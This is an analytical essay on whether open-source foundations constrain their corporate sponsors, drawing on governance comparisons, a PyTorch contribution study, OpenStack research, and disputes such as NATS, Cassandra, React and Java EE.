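Peter Zaitsev, a co-founder of the database company Percona, argues in *Open Source and Flawed Foundations* (2024) that a foundation acts in users' interest only if it owns all the relevant project assets and its governance serves users and the community, with equal treatment for every vendor. He has an interest in the question because Percona sells support for databases that other companies control. He wrote the article after a fight over the website software WordPress had shown how little the WordPress Foundation owned. His milder example is the MariaDB Foundation, which told him that it owned some trademarks,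 a web address and the code repository, while the MariaDB company owned other assets. He names the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF) as an example of a proper arrangement.

| Foundation | Does it own the assets? | Is it governed for users? |
|---|---|---|
| Linux Foundation (for the kernel) | No. Torvalds owns the name, and authors keep the copyright. | Weakly. Companies fill up to 24 of 29 board seats, though maintainers decide on code. |
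| CNCF | Mostly. Names and logos must pass to the Linux Foundation. | Partly. User companies elect 2 of 11 technical committee members. |
| Eclipse | Mostly. It manages trademarks and hosts the code. | Partly. Developers elect directors but cannot vote on the bylaws. |
| Apache | Mostly. It holds trademarks, web addresses and repositories. | Mostly. Individuals elect the whole board, but only if other members have voted them in. |

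No foundation here fully meets either condition. Ordinary users have almost no formal power anywhere. The CNCF gives votes to users, but those users are organizations, some of them very large. Apache comes closest on governance, and its members earn their votes by contributing.

Zaitsev's demand that a foundation own everything is also doubtful when it comes to copyright. If a sponsor captured the board of a foundation that owned the copyright in all its code, the foundation could relicense that code. This is much harder when copyright is spread among many contributors, as it is in the Linux kernel. A foundation may therefore protect users better by holding the project's name and leaving the copyright with contributors.

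### Powers that nobody uses

Bylaws can give a foundation the power to refuse a sponsor, but they don't show whether it would use that power. The Linux Foundation's board can expel a member for any reason, but its directors are colleagues from member companies and may never want to. Apache's board can dissolve a committee that one company dominates, but it would then need other people to maintain the software.

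Minutes help only a little, because a unanimous vote doesn't show whether anyone disagreed beforehand. The CNCF's charter amendment of June 2025 and Microsoft's replacement seat at Eclipse both passed unanimously.

NATS is an example of a foundation leaving a power unused for years. The CNCF says that Synadia promised in writing, when it donated the project in 2018, to hand over the trademarks, and that Synadia's chief executive had known the foundation's rule from the start. After the baseball dispute ended, the CNCF reimbursed Synadia $10,000 for registration costs, but the transfer still did not happen. The CNCF did not challenge the registrations until 2025, when Synadia wanted to leave. By then Synadia's lawyers were arguing that the foundation's documents were "too vague" to apply to NATS.

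## Measurements and interviews: what changes when a company hands a project over

Bylaws and minutes do not show whether a foundation affects its sponsor when there is no open dispute. A few researchers have used public records of who changed the code and when to compare open-source projects before and after a company gave up control. Others have interviewed people at the companies.

### PyTorch before and after 2022

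Meta created PyTorch, software for building and running neural networks, and released it in 2017 under a license that lets anyone use and change the code. In September 2022 Meta moved it to a new PyTorch Foundation inside the Linux Foundation. According to Meta's *Announcing the PyTorch Foundation to Accelerate Progress in AI Research* (2022), the governing body would consist of representatives from AMD, Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Meta, Microsoft Azure and Nvidia. Seven more companies joined during 2023, making Meta one of thirteen.

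Yue and Nagle (2025), in *Igniting Innovation*, chose this case because the license stayed the same. Anyone could use the code freely before and after the move, so only control over PyTorch's future changed. They expected this to matter because of what economists call hold-up, where a platform's owner changes course after others have spent money fitting their products to it. This is close to the lock-in that Lee described. A chip maker has to write code that makes PyTorch run well on its chips, and Meta could have dropped support for them. A company that builds an app with PyTorch is safer because it relies on the parts that all users share. If fear of Meta had kept companies away, the handover should have attracted chip makers more than app developers or cloud providers.

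Yue and Nagle collected the contributions of 4,138 people who changed PyTorch's code between April 2020 and September 2023. They identified employers from work email addresses and public profiles, and checked the most active contributors by hand. They assigned 1,402 people to Meta, 265 to chip makers and 304 to other companies. The rest worked at universities or had no known employer. A handful of companies had learned in the spring of 2022 that Meta planned to hand PyTorch over, so they treated April to September of that year as a transition period.

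The study's method, difference-in-differences, compares the change in one group's activity with the change in another's over the same months, so that anything affecting both groups equally cancels out. The first comparison group was the contributors with no known company. The table gives the share of each group that changed the code at least once in an average month, calculated from the study's estimates.

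| Contributors | Before April 2022 | April to September 2022 | From October 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 12% | 16% | 12% |
| All other companies | 11% | 15% | 15% |
| Chip makers only | 10% | 18% | 20% |
| App developers and cloud providers only | 12% | 12% | 11% |
| No known company | 4% | 4% | 4% |

Chip makers account for the whole increase among other companies. The paper reports that their rate rose 47 percent, but its estimates imply that it about doubled. The chip makers' gain is statistically clear. The combined gain for other companies, including chip makers, is clear during the transition but too noisy afterwards to rule out chance.

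OpenAI released ChatGPT about two months after the handover, and the rush into AI that followed could have brought chip makers to PyTorch anyway. To check this, Yue and Nagle looked at TensorFlow, a rival that Google still controlled. Chip makers did not increase their work there relative to other companies. Chip makers working on PyTorch also weren't simply filling in for departing Meta engineers, since outside companies tended to do less in the parts of PyTorch where Meta did less.

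This is the best evidence that a handover changes how other companies behave. They acted as if Meta had given up something real. It also fits the idea that a sponsor attracts investment from its rivals by giving up the power to use the platform against them.

A seat on the board seems to have mattered less than Meta's loss of sole control. Contributions rose most among chip makers that were not on the first board, while Microsoft and Amazon, which had seats from the start, did not contribute more. Nvidia, which also had a seat, contributed less after the change. Yue and Nagle speculate that Nvidia already had a strong position under Meta and lost influence when more companies gained a say.

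The evidence is limited because it comes from one handover, which affected every PyTorch contributor at the same time. The Linux Foundation took technical control of only the main code repository, and when the TensorFlow comparison covers that repository alone, the chip makers' extra gain shrinks by about a third and becomes only marginally significant. The paper calls these results equivalent, which seems generous. Nagle's research group also receives money from the Linux Foundation, although the paper states that the foundation had no role in the design or analysis. The study found little or no net gain in activity once Meta's decline was included, which is probably not the result the foundation would have preferred.

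### Lost control or lost interest

Meta's staff became more active during the transition and then returned to roughly their earlier rate. Yue and Nagle's theory predicts a decline, because a company with less say over a project's future has less reason to pay for it, but they call their evidence for a decline inconclusive. The drop is too small to distinguish from chance when compared with the whole period since April 2020. It is statistically clear if the comparison starts in May 2020 or any later month, because Meta's activity had been climbing before the handover.

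Meta may also have stepped back for its own reasons. The number of experienced Meta contributors who stopped for good jumped just before the public announcement, when the new board could not yet have decided anything. It seems that Meta already planned to spend less on PyTorch and wanted others to share the cost. Meta then laid off about 11,000 employees in November 2022, which affects every later month in the study. Yue and Nagle acknowledge that they cannot isolate the effect on Meta, because Meta chose when to make the change. They speculate that sole control had become less valuable to the company over the years. If so, Meta gave up a power that it no longer expected to need. According to the theory, a company sacrifices least by giving up power at that point.

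Meta also kept the most direct form of control. In July 2024, almost two years after the handover, only Meta employees could still give final approval to a change, because PyTorch's public code mirrored a version inside Meta. The foundation's board does not make day-to-day technical decisions. The Linux Foundation told Yue and Nagle that companies brought the board concerns such as support for different makers' chips, but the paper reports no decision that went against Meta.

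Mozilla, the main sponsor of the programming language Rust, laid off staff in 2020. Németh and Wachs (2025), in *Anchor Sponsor Firms in Open Source Software Ecosystems*, found a marked slowdown afterwards in new developers and projects entering Rust, although no foundation had refused Mozilla anything. A similar slowdown after a handover could therefore come from cuts in the sponsor's budget rather than from the foundation's new rules.

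### OpenStack's neutral board and its dominated projects

Rackspace, a web-hosting company, started OpenStack with NASA in 2010 and gave the project and its trademark to a new OpenStack Foundation in 2012. Linux Today's *OpenStack Faces the Terrible Twos* lists AT&T, Canonical, HP, IBM, Red Hat and SUSE alongside Rackspace as Platinum members, the top paying class. The next class, Gold, included Cisco, Dell and Yahoo. Platinum members appointed eight of the board's 24 directors, Gold members elected eight, and individual members, who paid nothing, elected the other eight.

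Paying companies therefore held two-thirds of the seats, but Rackspace could appoint only one director. Like IBM at Eclipse, it gave up its special position voluntarily. Jim Curry, a Rackspace executive who helped start OpenStack, told Linux Today that a project controlled by one company has "more control in the short term" and that projects with many participants are more likely to split.

The OpenStack Foundation grew quickly. Linux Pro Magazine's *OpenStack, Open Source* reported 800 member organizations and 2,000 code contributors when a SUSE director chaired the board. The foundation later took on other projects, was renamed the OpenInfra Foundation, and merged with the Linux Foundation in 2025. Mark Collier, one of OpenStack's founders, has since joined the PyTorch Foundation and writes that he can apply his OpenStack experience there.

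Splitting the board seats did not stop single companies from dominating individual projects in OpenStack, which has hundreds of them. *Commercial Participation in OpenStack* (Zhang, He and Zhou, 2022) found that companies made about 90 percent of the code changes in each version. It counts a project as dominated when one company contributes more than half of its changes, which may be true of about 70 percent of the projects in each version. *Corporate Dominance in Open Source Ecosystems* (2022), which uses a measure from economics, found dominance in over 73 percent of OpenStack's code repositories. In each version, about a quarter of the participating companies dominated at least one repository.

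PyTorch would qualify too, since Meta made over 70 percent of the changes during the period Yue and Nagle studied. A foundation can therefore have several companies on its board while its project depends on one company's engineers. The OpenStack Foundation's bylaws divided votes on budgets and trademarks, but no bylaw could make a second company assign programmers to a project that did not interest it.

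Zhang and colleagues also surveyed developers, and 18 of the 34 who answered thought that fewer other companies take part when one company dominates. One respondent wrote that smaller participants worry about being "free labor to the main sponsor of the project". The group's earlier statistical work on OpenStack also found fewer other companies and volunteers in projects where one company did more of the work. The survey is small, but the developer's worry resembles the one that Yue and Nagle attribute to chip makers, and here it persisted under a foundation.

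*Corporate Dominance in Open Source Ecosystems* found that dominated projects were less likely to survive, but dominance may not be the cause. A project that interests only one company is probably weaker from the start. Decline may also lead to dominance. One of the study's five patterns of dominance is called "last remaining", which suggests that one company is still working on the project after the others have left.

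Rackspace provides the best example of what happens when a dominant company leaves. It launched a networking project called quark within OpenStack and withdrew from it in the fifteenth version, after which the project became inactive. No rule prevented Rackspace from withdrawing, and the foundation could not make the company's engineers stay. In terms of the earlier model, nearly all of the project's value left with the sponsor.

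Zhang and colleagues report that more than half of the companies that joined OpenStack in a given version later withdrew, and that the number of contributing companies fell from 222 in the fourteenth version to 86 in the twenty-fourth. *Turnover of Companies in OpenStack* reports a loss of about 12 percent of companies from one version to the next. In its survey of developers, the most common reason for leaving was that the company had either achieved its goals or failed to. One developer said his employer's attempt to build a public cloud had not worked out. Developers also gave reasons related to the community, but this evidence suggests that most companies left for business reasons rather than because they had lost an argument.

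### What companies hope to gain

Interviews can reveal motives that a record of code changes cannot. *Characterising Open Source Co-opetition in Company-hosted Open Source Software Projects* (Osborne et al., 2024) examines TensorFlow, Transformers (a library from the AI company Hugging Face), and PyTorch before its handover to a foundation. In all three, the host company wrote about 80 percent of the code changes. It also had decision-making power that outside companies lacked, including the power to change the license. A company that wants outsiders to invest more can remove their worry about this power by giving the project to a foundation.

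Individual developers inside a company often champion donating its AI software to a foundation. They may welcome limits on their employer that its executives never considered, which would help explain why a sponsor can later be surprised by what it gave up.

*Why do companies create and how do they succeed with a vendor-led…* (Yenişen Yavuz, Riehle and Mehrotra, 2025) is a study of LF Edge, a foundation that software and hardware companies lead under the Linux Foundation. Its members include Intel, IBM and Red Hat, and its projects serve "edge" devices, which process data near its source, such as sensors in a factory. The study draws on interviews with key participants and on public documents, including meeting minutes. It identifies 18 motives for taking part, in four groups: revenue, competition, productivity and innovation, and reputation. It also lists 52 good practices for running such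 a foundation, covering governance, efficiency and the long-term survival of projects.

Their review of earlier research found that, besides the familiar motives of saving money and weakening a dominant competitor, companies hope to set an industry standard and attract future employees. A large foundation such as the Linux Foundation also saves them work by offering ready-made bylaws and bookkeeping.

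Yenişen Yavuz and colleagues add that members of such foundations tend to cooperate on software that gives none of them a competitive advantage. This may be the main reason refusals are rare. A company usually keeps the software it most wants to control, so a foundation receives projects its sponsor has little reason to fight over. The exceptions are companies, such as Synadia, whose business depends on the project they gave away.

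The closest thing to a refusal in this research is resistance from developers. The same review cites several studies in which developers objected when a company pushed its own agenda or assigned so many engineers to a project that it threatened to take over. Such objections may change a company's mind, but they don't come from a foundation.

The LF Edge study examined why companies take part and how such foundations succeed, not whether the foundation had ever refused a member, so a refusal could appear only as a problem that somebody had solved. Research on a single working foundation also probably misses companies that left in frustration. Those that remain have good reason to describe their disagreements politely, even to a researcher, because they still have to work together.

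### Why a count of contributions cannot show a veto

Contribution records supply only part of the evidence needed to show a constraint, because they cover only the code the sponsor wrote afterwards. If Meta had planned to drop support for AMD's chips and PyTorch's board had talked it out of the plan, the records would show AMD's engineers carrying on as before. If Meta had instead got everything it wanted and moved half its team to another product, the records would show a steep fall in Meta's contributions, which a careless reader might take as proof that the foundation had taken control.

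A refusal can also go unnoticed when a company keeps the rejected change in its private version of the software. In the OpenInfra Foundation's *Stewardship, Not Ownership*, Collier recalls that OpenStack fragmented through companies' well-meant extensions and optimizations that never made it back into the shared code, and rarely through forks or public conflict. A company whose change the project rejected could do the same thing. Its contributions would drop a little, nobody would complain, and the foundation's name would stay on a version the company no longer used. Some of the decline that looks like lost interest may therefore result from small refusals.

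Rejected code changes would be a better measure. GitHub, where most open-source projects keep their code, usually preserves rejected proposals as well as accepted ones, so a researcher could compare how often people outside the sponsor rejected its proposals before and after a handover. PyTorch would be a poor test case because Meta's employees had the final say in both periods. A clear rise in rejections would show that maintainers had become more independent, but it would take board records to show that the foundation played a part. Those records are least complete on the subjects that matter most, such as trademarks and legal threats.

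None of these studies records a foundation voting down its sponsor. The power to do so can still have an effect if everyone expects it to be used when needed. Chip makers spent more engineering time on PyTorch once Meta could no longer decide its future alone. If they judged correctly, Meta lost the option of cutting them off, but the evidence for that comes only from the chip makers' behavior. Meta has not publicly tried to cut anyone off, so the board has not had to stop it, and the chip makers may have judged wrongly.

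## Disputes in which a foundation held a company to its terms

Some foundations, unlike PyTorch's, have openly refused a company. Four of these disputes, with Synadia, DataStax, Facebook and Oracle, left enough letters, minutes and statements to show who gave way.

### NATS: a company asks for its project back

NATS is software that passes messages between programs, and companies such as Walmart and Volvo use it. Derek Collison created it, and his company, Synadia, gave it to the Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF) in 2018. On March 27, 2025, Synadia's lawyers wrote to the foundation to get NATS back. According to Runtime's *Synadia backs down from CNCF trademark dispute*, the lawyers demanded control of the nats.io web address and the project's code repository within two weeks.

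According to The Stack, Synadia claimed that it had done 97 percent of the work on NATS and that the project had "failed to thrive" at the CNCF. Synadia also still held the trademark, and its lawyers maintained that its earlier agreement to hand over the name was "not an actual assignment of any rights".

Synadia wanted to stop others from selling products based on NATS without paying for its development. Its exit proposal, which a user quoted on Hacker News (2025), would have required a commercial license for particular uses, such as selling NATS as a managed service. When the CNCF accused Synadia of turning the project into a closed product, the company answered that it had "never considered blanket relicensing of the codebase". The two descriptions are compatible, because the proposed license would have changed little for most users but would not have been open source, since it closed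 off one line of business.

CNCF made the dispute public on April 24. It said that more than 700 other organizations had contributed to NATS. That and Synadia's 97 percent can both be true if most of those organizations sent only a few fixes. CNCF also complained that maintainers linked to Synadia appeared to have voted privately to leave. The foundation refused the demands, petitioned to cancel Synadia's trademark registrations, began a review of the project's health and called for new maintainers.

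The CNCF had weakened its position by never taking ownership of the NATS trademark. Collison told Runtime that Synadia had thought it had to transfer the trademark only once NATS "graduated", the CNCF's highest stage of maturity, which NATS had not reached. Chris Aniszczyk, the CNCF's chief technology officer, said that the foundation had more than 200 projects and had assumed members would follow rules they had signed.

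During the dispute with Major League Baseball in 2018 and 2019, the CNCF let Synadia choose between renaming the open-source project and keeping "NATS" as its own commercial brand, or settling with the league and then handing the name over. Synadia settled. If it had renamed the project, it could have sold its own version as NATS in 2025 on whatever terms it liked.

Five days after the CNCF's post, Collison told Runtime that Synadia would transfer the trademark because "the damage to the ecosystem and the ugliness" were not worth it. He still hoped for a compromise between forking the project and archiving it, which would leave the trademark with the CNCF but end the CNCF's support. The May 1 settlement involved neither. Under the terms that CNCF (2025) announced, Synadia gave up both trademark registrations and its claim to the web address and repository, and NATS stayed under its open license.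 Synadia kept its engineers, its role as a maintainer, and the right to sell products built on NATS. It may still turn the server code into a closed product, but only under a new name.

Collison's explanation points to public anger more than to the CNCF's powers, and Runtime describes a weekend of heavy criticism. But public anger did not stop HashiCorp from relicensing Terraform in 2023. Unlike HashiCorp, Synadia needed a web address and a repository that a foundation held. Without them, and with its trademark under challenge, Synadia would have had to persuade users to adopt a restricted version while the CNCF kept publishing the free one. The anger probably made Synadia give way sooner.

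According to the earlier model, Synadia should have been willing to leave, because it employed nearly everyone who understood the software. The Stack reported that it was very unclear whether anyone else would maintain NATS if the company stopped. But Collison valued the name more than the model suggests. He told Runtime that the brand had been his "full commitment" for 15 years.

The CNCF could have lost all of Synadia's work and still had some 200 other projects. The sponsors of those projects were also watching, which gave it a reason to refuse that the model leaves out. Dan Lorenc, who runs the security company Chainguard, said the foundation was right to defend its integrity.

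As of late 2026, the NATS settlement appears to be holding, and no closed fork by Synadia is known. Docket Alarm's *NATS.IO* lists the Linux Foundation's case against Synadia's registration as terminated, which is consistent with a completed trademark transfer but does not prove one. Because the two sides settled within a week, nobody ruled on whether the CNCF's charter can force a company to hand over a trademark, and another sponsor could try the same argument.

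I would grade this case as *blocked*, because Synadia dropped the plan and stayed. The grade is provisional, since a company that does almost all the work could put its best new features into its paid products and let the open version stagnate.

### Cassandra: Apache objects to one company's influence

Facebook developed the Cassandra database, which later became an Apache project. By 2016 its main developer was DataStax, which also sold a commercial database based on it. Jonathan Ellis, DataStax's co-founder and chief technology officer, had chaired the Apache project since its creation. Apache project chairs are officers whom the foundation's board appoints and directs, so Ellis had obligations to Apache as well as to his company.

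The Apache Software Foundation applied to register the Cassandra trademark in January 2016, according to TrademarkDir's *CASSANDRA Trademark*. In June, Apache's Chris Mattmann wrote to the Apache Cassandra mailing list (2016) that he saw "a bit of control going on". He pointed to the client driver, which other programs use to connect to the database. Ellis replied that he would gather ideas for attracting more varied contributors and would attend the board's meeting in person.

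Apache's board was concerned that the project's management committee was not independent and that "one company had undue influence", according to minutes quoted in MindMajix's *The fight for Apache Cassandra features significant issue with open source ventures* (2017). Jim Jagielski, a board member, said that Apache had tried many times to get the committee to act on alleged trademark violations. In August Ellis resigned as chair, and BigDATAwire (2016) reports that Nate McCall replaced him.

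Apache complained about who ran the project and how companies used its name, but did not demand DataStax's commercial code. It is unclear whether Ellis resigned because the board asked him to or because he expected it to ask.

Some contributors thought that Apache had misjudged DataStax. An outside developer whose add-on competed with one of DataStax's paid features wrote to the list that the company's people had always been supportive. Another participant later described how the committee had broken its own rule about stable releases so that Stratio, a smaller company, would not have to maintain a fork. Kelly Sommers, a prominent Cassandra user, said that Apache should have added people around DataStax's team instead of making the company reduce its role. These accounts suggest that DataStax often treated outsiders well, but the board objected to a company having the power to decide how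 outsiders were treated.

DataStax did pull back. In October 2016 it closed Planet Cassandra, an educational website it had run for the project, and moved the effort to its own DataStax Academy. Plushcap's *Take a bow Planet Cassandra* (2016), a summary of the company's announcement, mentions complaints that the site was not neutral between vendors, and says that DataStax gave the web address to the Apache project. Ellis also said the company would concentrate on its commercial product. But DataStax did not leave altogether, and late that year it offered the project its test suite, which the developers voted to accept.

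The project's reports to Apache's board, collected in the Apache Software Foundation's *Cassandra* (2026), show mixed results. In May 2017 McCall reported that developers were closing tickets faster than in the previous two quarters, and that November he wrote of "the lack of any vendor influence". In August 2017 he expected the next major version, 4.0, within a quarter, but the project was still working toward it in May 2019. McCall explained in 2018 that the project could take as long as it needed without pressure from vendors, but losing DataStax's engineers could also have caused the delay. The reports do not count contributions by employer, so they cannot show how much work DataStax withdrew.

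Apache had no power over the driver that Mattmann had complained about. In 2018 DataStax changed the legal terms for contributing to its Java driver, which prevented some users from contributing. The Apache project persuaded the company to reverse the change, but DataStax declined its request for the driver itself. The Java driver had become part of the Apache project by early 2024. Around the beginning of 2026, DataStax, by then owned by IBM, finished transferring four more drivers.

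Apache changed DataStax's role. The company lost the chair and adjusted how it promoted the database, and the management committee grew from 21 members in August 2017 to 38 in August 2024. Apache had no effect on the drivers for about seven years. DataStax made the later donations after its plans had changed, and nothing in the reports suggests that Apache forced them.

### React: a ban that started an argument

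Apache's dispute with Facebook began in April 2017 when, according to the programmer Noah Kantrowitz, a member of the Cassandra project's team asked Apache's legal staff whether Cassandra could include RocksDB, a data-storage library from Facebook. RocksDB had the same license as React, Facebook's popular library for building web pages.

Facebook had used this license for React since October 2014. It combined a standard open-source license with a separate grant of patent rights, which ended if the user sued Facebook over any patent, even one unrelated to React. For example, a company that had built its website with React would have lost its patent rights to React if it sued Facebook for copying an unrelated invention. Under Apache's own license, a user loses patent rights only by claiming that the licensed software itself infringes a patent.

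In July 2017 Apache added the license to its "Category X", the list of licenses that no Apache project may depend on. It objected that the patent terms put a risk on users that was "imbalanced in favor of the licensor", according to InfoQ (2017).

Facebook changed RocksDB's license almost immediately, according to Meshed Insights' *Apache Bans Facebook's License Combo* (2017). RocksDB moved to the Apache License, with a second open-source license as an alternative. Facebook may have had its own reason to want RocksDB inside Cassandra, because Instagram, which it owned, used Cassandra.

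React took longer. Joan Touzet, a member of Apache, asked Facebook on React's public repository to make the same change. In August, in *Explaining React's license*, Facebook apologized for the confusion but kept the license. In mid-September Matt Mullenweg, the founding developer of WordPress, announced that WordPress would stop using React. GitLab, a company that hosts code, had also suspended work with another Facebook project over the same terms. On September 22 Facebook announced that React would move to the MIT License, a short, permissive license without the patent clause.

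Apache probably started the argument over React's license, and the loss of a large user, WordPress, probably ended it. React had used the license for nearly three years without much protest before Apache banned it. IPWatchdog's *Facebook drops efficient infringement clause from its React software license* (2017) presents the change as a response to that ban, but the dates suggest a smaller role for Apache. Facebook kept the license for about two months after the ban, then changed it about a week after WordPress decided to drop React. The ban applied only to Apache's own projects, as Black Duck points out, whereas a huge number of websites run on WordPress.

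Facebook may also have lost little by giving way. InfoQ quotes a commentator who searched briefly for patents covering React and found none. If Facebook held no such patents, withdrawing permission to use them would have hurt no one, and the clause protected the company mainly by worrying other companies' lawyers.

This case is weaker evidence about sponsors than the others because Facebook had not given React to Apache, and Apache held none of the project's assets. Facebook was probably among Apache's corporate donors at the time, but Apache can do without any one ordinary sponsor, so the money is unlikely to have affected the decision. Apache changed Facebook's plans for RocksDB, but its ban alone had no effect on React.

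### Java EE: Oracle gives away the code and keeps the name

In the Java EE dispute, by contrast, the company owned the name and the foundation needed it. Java EE (Enterprise Edition) was a set of specifications for business software that runs on servers. A program written to the specifications could run on Oracle's server, IBM's or Red Hat's. Oracle controlled the trademarks, and a company that wanted to put the Java logo on its product had to sign a license, typically for millions of dollars a year. In 2017 Oracle announced that it would move Java EE to the Eclipse Foundation. Oracle was a member of the foundation and had a director on its board.

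Oracle contributed GlassFish, its open-source server, to Eclipse and published for the first time the tests that show whether a product meets the specifications. Milinkovich told developers on a mailing list in May 2019 that Eclipse also owned the GlassFish name. Oracle and Eclipse had still not settled what would happen to the name "Java" or to "javax", which begins the addresses that programs use to find Java EE features. If an address changes, developers have to edit and rebuild every program that uses it.

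Talks on those points lasted well over a year. In October 2018, according to the Eclipse Foundation's *Minutes of a Meeting of the Board of Directors* (2018), Milinkovich warned of "significant risk" that the agreements would not end on favorable terms. By March 2019 the companies on the project's steering committee, which included IBM, Red Hat and Fujitsu, were losing patience. The minutes of Jakarta EE (2019), as the project is now called, show that they gave Oracle until April 1 to sign its participation agreement. Red Hat agreed on the understanding that there would be no further extension, and was concerned about Eclipse's growing legal fees.

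The delay also slowed the engineers, because the Eclipse Foundation's release instructions (2019) barred projects from publishing test builds of their programming interfaces through the usual channels until the trademark agreement was final.

The committee's April 2 minutes set out a compromise. The project could keep using the javax label but not change anything under it, and new features would go under a new label, "jakarta". Oracle signed its participation agreement that week. The project also had to rename its specifications. The Eclipse Foundation announced the outcome on May 3 in its *Update on Jakarta EE Rights to Java Trademarks*. The two sides agreed not to explain in that announcement why the talks had failed.

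In an interview that the Eclipse Foundation later published, Milinkovich said that Oracle regarded javax as its trademark and wanted "elements of control" over how anything under that label developed. He said the law required the foundation, which was then a trade association, to act for the industry as a whole and not for one vendor. Eclipse decided to go without the trademark license and ask only for permission to copy and revise the text of the specifications.

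nipafx's *Jakarta EE, javax, And A Week Of Turmoil* quotes a more dramatic account that spread online. In it, the developer Markus Karg wrote that Oracle had demanded that Eclipse ship its products only with Java runtimes (the programs that run Java software) certified by Oracle and its licensees. Karg thought that Eclipse could have lost its tax exemption by agreeing, and that this was why the talks broke down.

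Milinkovich said that people had confused two separate items in the same board minutes. The 2018 minutes support him. They list the Jakarta agreements under one heading and a plan to include a runtime with Eclipse's own programming tool under another. Only the version of the planned runtime, OpenJ9, that IBM sold was certified. Oracle's director, Donald Smith, proposed that Eclipse ship only certified runtimes, which would have excluded the free version of OpenJ9, and offered Oracle staff to help build them.

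Karg was nevertheless right that Oracle had asked for certified runtimes, as Milinkovich confirmed. The Jakarta settlement included a related condition. Companies that claim to meet a specification still using the javax label must test on, and ship with, certified runtimes that Oracle has licensed. Java EE had imposed the same requirement, which no longer applies to specifications that drop the label. Karg was probably wrong that the request about Eclipse's own programming tool caused the breakdown.

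The first version under the new arrangement, Jakarta EE 8, came out in 2019 and was technically the same as Java EE 8. The main change planned for Jakarta EE 9 was to move everything from javax to jakarta, according to agilejava.eu's *2019 Summary*. The failed talks created work largely for people who had not taken part in them. Server makers had to find ways to support both names, and developers had to update their programs.

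Oracle and Eclipse constrained each other. Oracle wanted a say in how the specifications developed, and Eclipse *blocked* this for everything outside the frozen label. Vendors now needed only to join the Jakarta working group to use its brand, instead of buying a license from Oracle. But Oracle *reshaped* Eclipse's plan to keep developing Java EE under its existing labels. Oracle also *blocked* Eclipse's plan to ship OpenJ9 with its programming tool, at least for the time being. Because of OpenJ9's license, shipping it would have needed a unanimous board vote, so Oracle's one director could probably have stopped it alone.

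Oracle may have minded losing its say in new features less than it would have minded losing the Java name. By Milinkovich's account, Oracle had concluded that it was better off inviting its partners to help set the direction as business moved to the cloud. Eclipse's refusal therefore took away control that Oracle had already partly decided to share.

### What each foundation held when it refused

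| Dispute | Who held the name | What the foundation could withhold | Who gave way |
|---|---|---|---|
| NATS | Synadia, which had promised in writing to transfer it | The web address and the repository | Synadia |
| Cassandra | Apache | The chair, and permission to use the name | DataStax, except on its drivers |
| React | Facebook | Only the use of React in Apache projects | Facebook, after WordPress also objected |
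| Java EE | Oracle | Its agreement to Oracle's terms | Both, in part |

A name mattered most when users would have followed it. Oracle's javax name was valuable because millions of lines of existing code used it, and Eclipse could not match that value by inventing a better name.

A written transfer is useful only if the foundation completes it before a dispute begins. Apache did not have to argue with DataStax about who owned "Cassandra". The CNCF had a written promise but still had to file petitions and appeal to the public, and it might have struggled if Synadia had been prepared for a long legal fight. Oracle announced the Java EE move before it and Eclipse had agreed on the names, and Eclipse's position weakened as it took on more of the work. By October 2018 Milinkovich was telling his board that staff could not sustain their "extraordinary effort" on the project for long. Eclipse could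 not abandon the move without wasting that effort, whereas Oracle could wait.

Eclipse could refuse Oracle's terms because IBM, Red Hat, Fujitsu and smaller companies were also paying for the project. They competed with Oracle, and at the committee's March meetings they pressed for the same participation terms for every member. If Eclipse had given Oracle special control, it would have risked losing them. Apache and the CNCF depended even less on any single company, since Apache sells no board seats and NATS was a small part of the CNCF's work.

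None of the three needed the company's money, but two depended on its engineers. Synadia did nearly all the work on NATS, and DataStax had built much of Cassandra. The earlier prediction was that a refusal would be less likely to hold in those conditions, but both held. The prediction may overestimate how willing companies are to leave a name their customers know, or the CNCF and Apache may have been unusually willing to risk a project's future on a principle. Even a successful refusal can hurt a project. Apache got its independent committee for Cassandra, but DataStax, which had done most of the work, turned its attention to a product that Apache did not control.

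## Disputes the sponsor won, or in which the foundation stayed out

The foundations in the previous section resisted companies that wanted control. In four other disputes, the foundation changed its own rules in its sponsors' favor, took the sponsor's side, or did nothing. These foundations were the Linux Foundation, the WordPress Foundation, the .NET Foundation and Ruby Central, and each had some power it could have used.

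### The Linux Foundation drops its elected seats

Until January 2016, an individual could join the Linux Foundation for $99 and help choose its board. According to The Register's *Linux Foundation quietly scraps individual memberships* (2016), the old bylaws let individual members appoint two at-large directors, who do not represent a particular member company. New bylaws dated January 15 removed that clause. Individuals could still pay to become "supporters" and get an email address and discounts, but no vote.

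Karen Sandler had been planning to run for one of the two seats. She was executive director of the Software Freedom Conservancy, a charity whose work includes enforcing the GPL, the Linux kernel's license. The GPL requires a company that distributes software derived from the code to publish its own source code too. The Conservancy was helping to pay for a lawsuit in Germany in which Christoph Hellwig, a kernel developer, accused VMware of breaking the GPL. VMware was a member of the Linux Foundation.

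Sandler announced her candidacy in a talk in September 2015. She repeated it on January 18, 2016, in *I'm Running for the Linux Foundation Board of Directors*, a blog post in which she praised the foundation for letting individuals elect directors. She evidently did not know that the bylaws had changed three days earlier.

The programmer Matthew Garrett made the change widely known. According to LWN's *Garrett* (2016), he speculated from its timing that the VMware lawsuit had prompted it.

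The Linux Foundation replied that the board's structure had not changed. It had kept the two sitting at-large directors, Larry Augustin and Bdale Garbee, and the kernel developers still appointed a director. The foundation said it had acted on a "long-discussed perception" that it could offer individual supporters more value, and that it wanted to recruit community directors the way other leading organizations did. It also condemned personal and often sexist attacks on Sandler.

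Grant Likely, the kernel developers' director, supported this account, posting as glikely (2016) in *The Linux Foundation changes its bylaws*. He said that he had voted for the change, that it had been under discussion for years, and that the individual class did not represent developers well. His word carries some weight because he did not owe his seat to a paying company. But he gave no dates, and another LWN reader asked what had been wrong with the old system and got no answer. A different reader had tried to join about two months before the change and was told that the foundation was not accepting individuals while it worked on the program. The board was therefore probably preparing the change by November 2015, still after Sandler's talk.

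The assurance about the two directors lasted less than ten months. In November 2016 the Linux Foundation replaced Augustin and Garbee with Erica Brescia, a co-founder of the software company Bitnami, and Nithya Ruff of Western Digital (Linux Foundation, 2016). The number of at-large seats stayed the same, but individual members no longer had any part in filling them.

In Network World's *Why did Linux Foundation cut independent board seats*, Sandler was more cautious than her supporters and declined to tie the change to her candidacy. She pointed out that the two seats were a small minority, so losing them might matter only on "very hotly contested issues". She also said some companies had stopped funding the Conservancy as a direct result of the VMware suit. That is better evidence of corporate pressure than anything known about the Linux Foundation's vote, although the pressure was on a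 different nonprofit.

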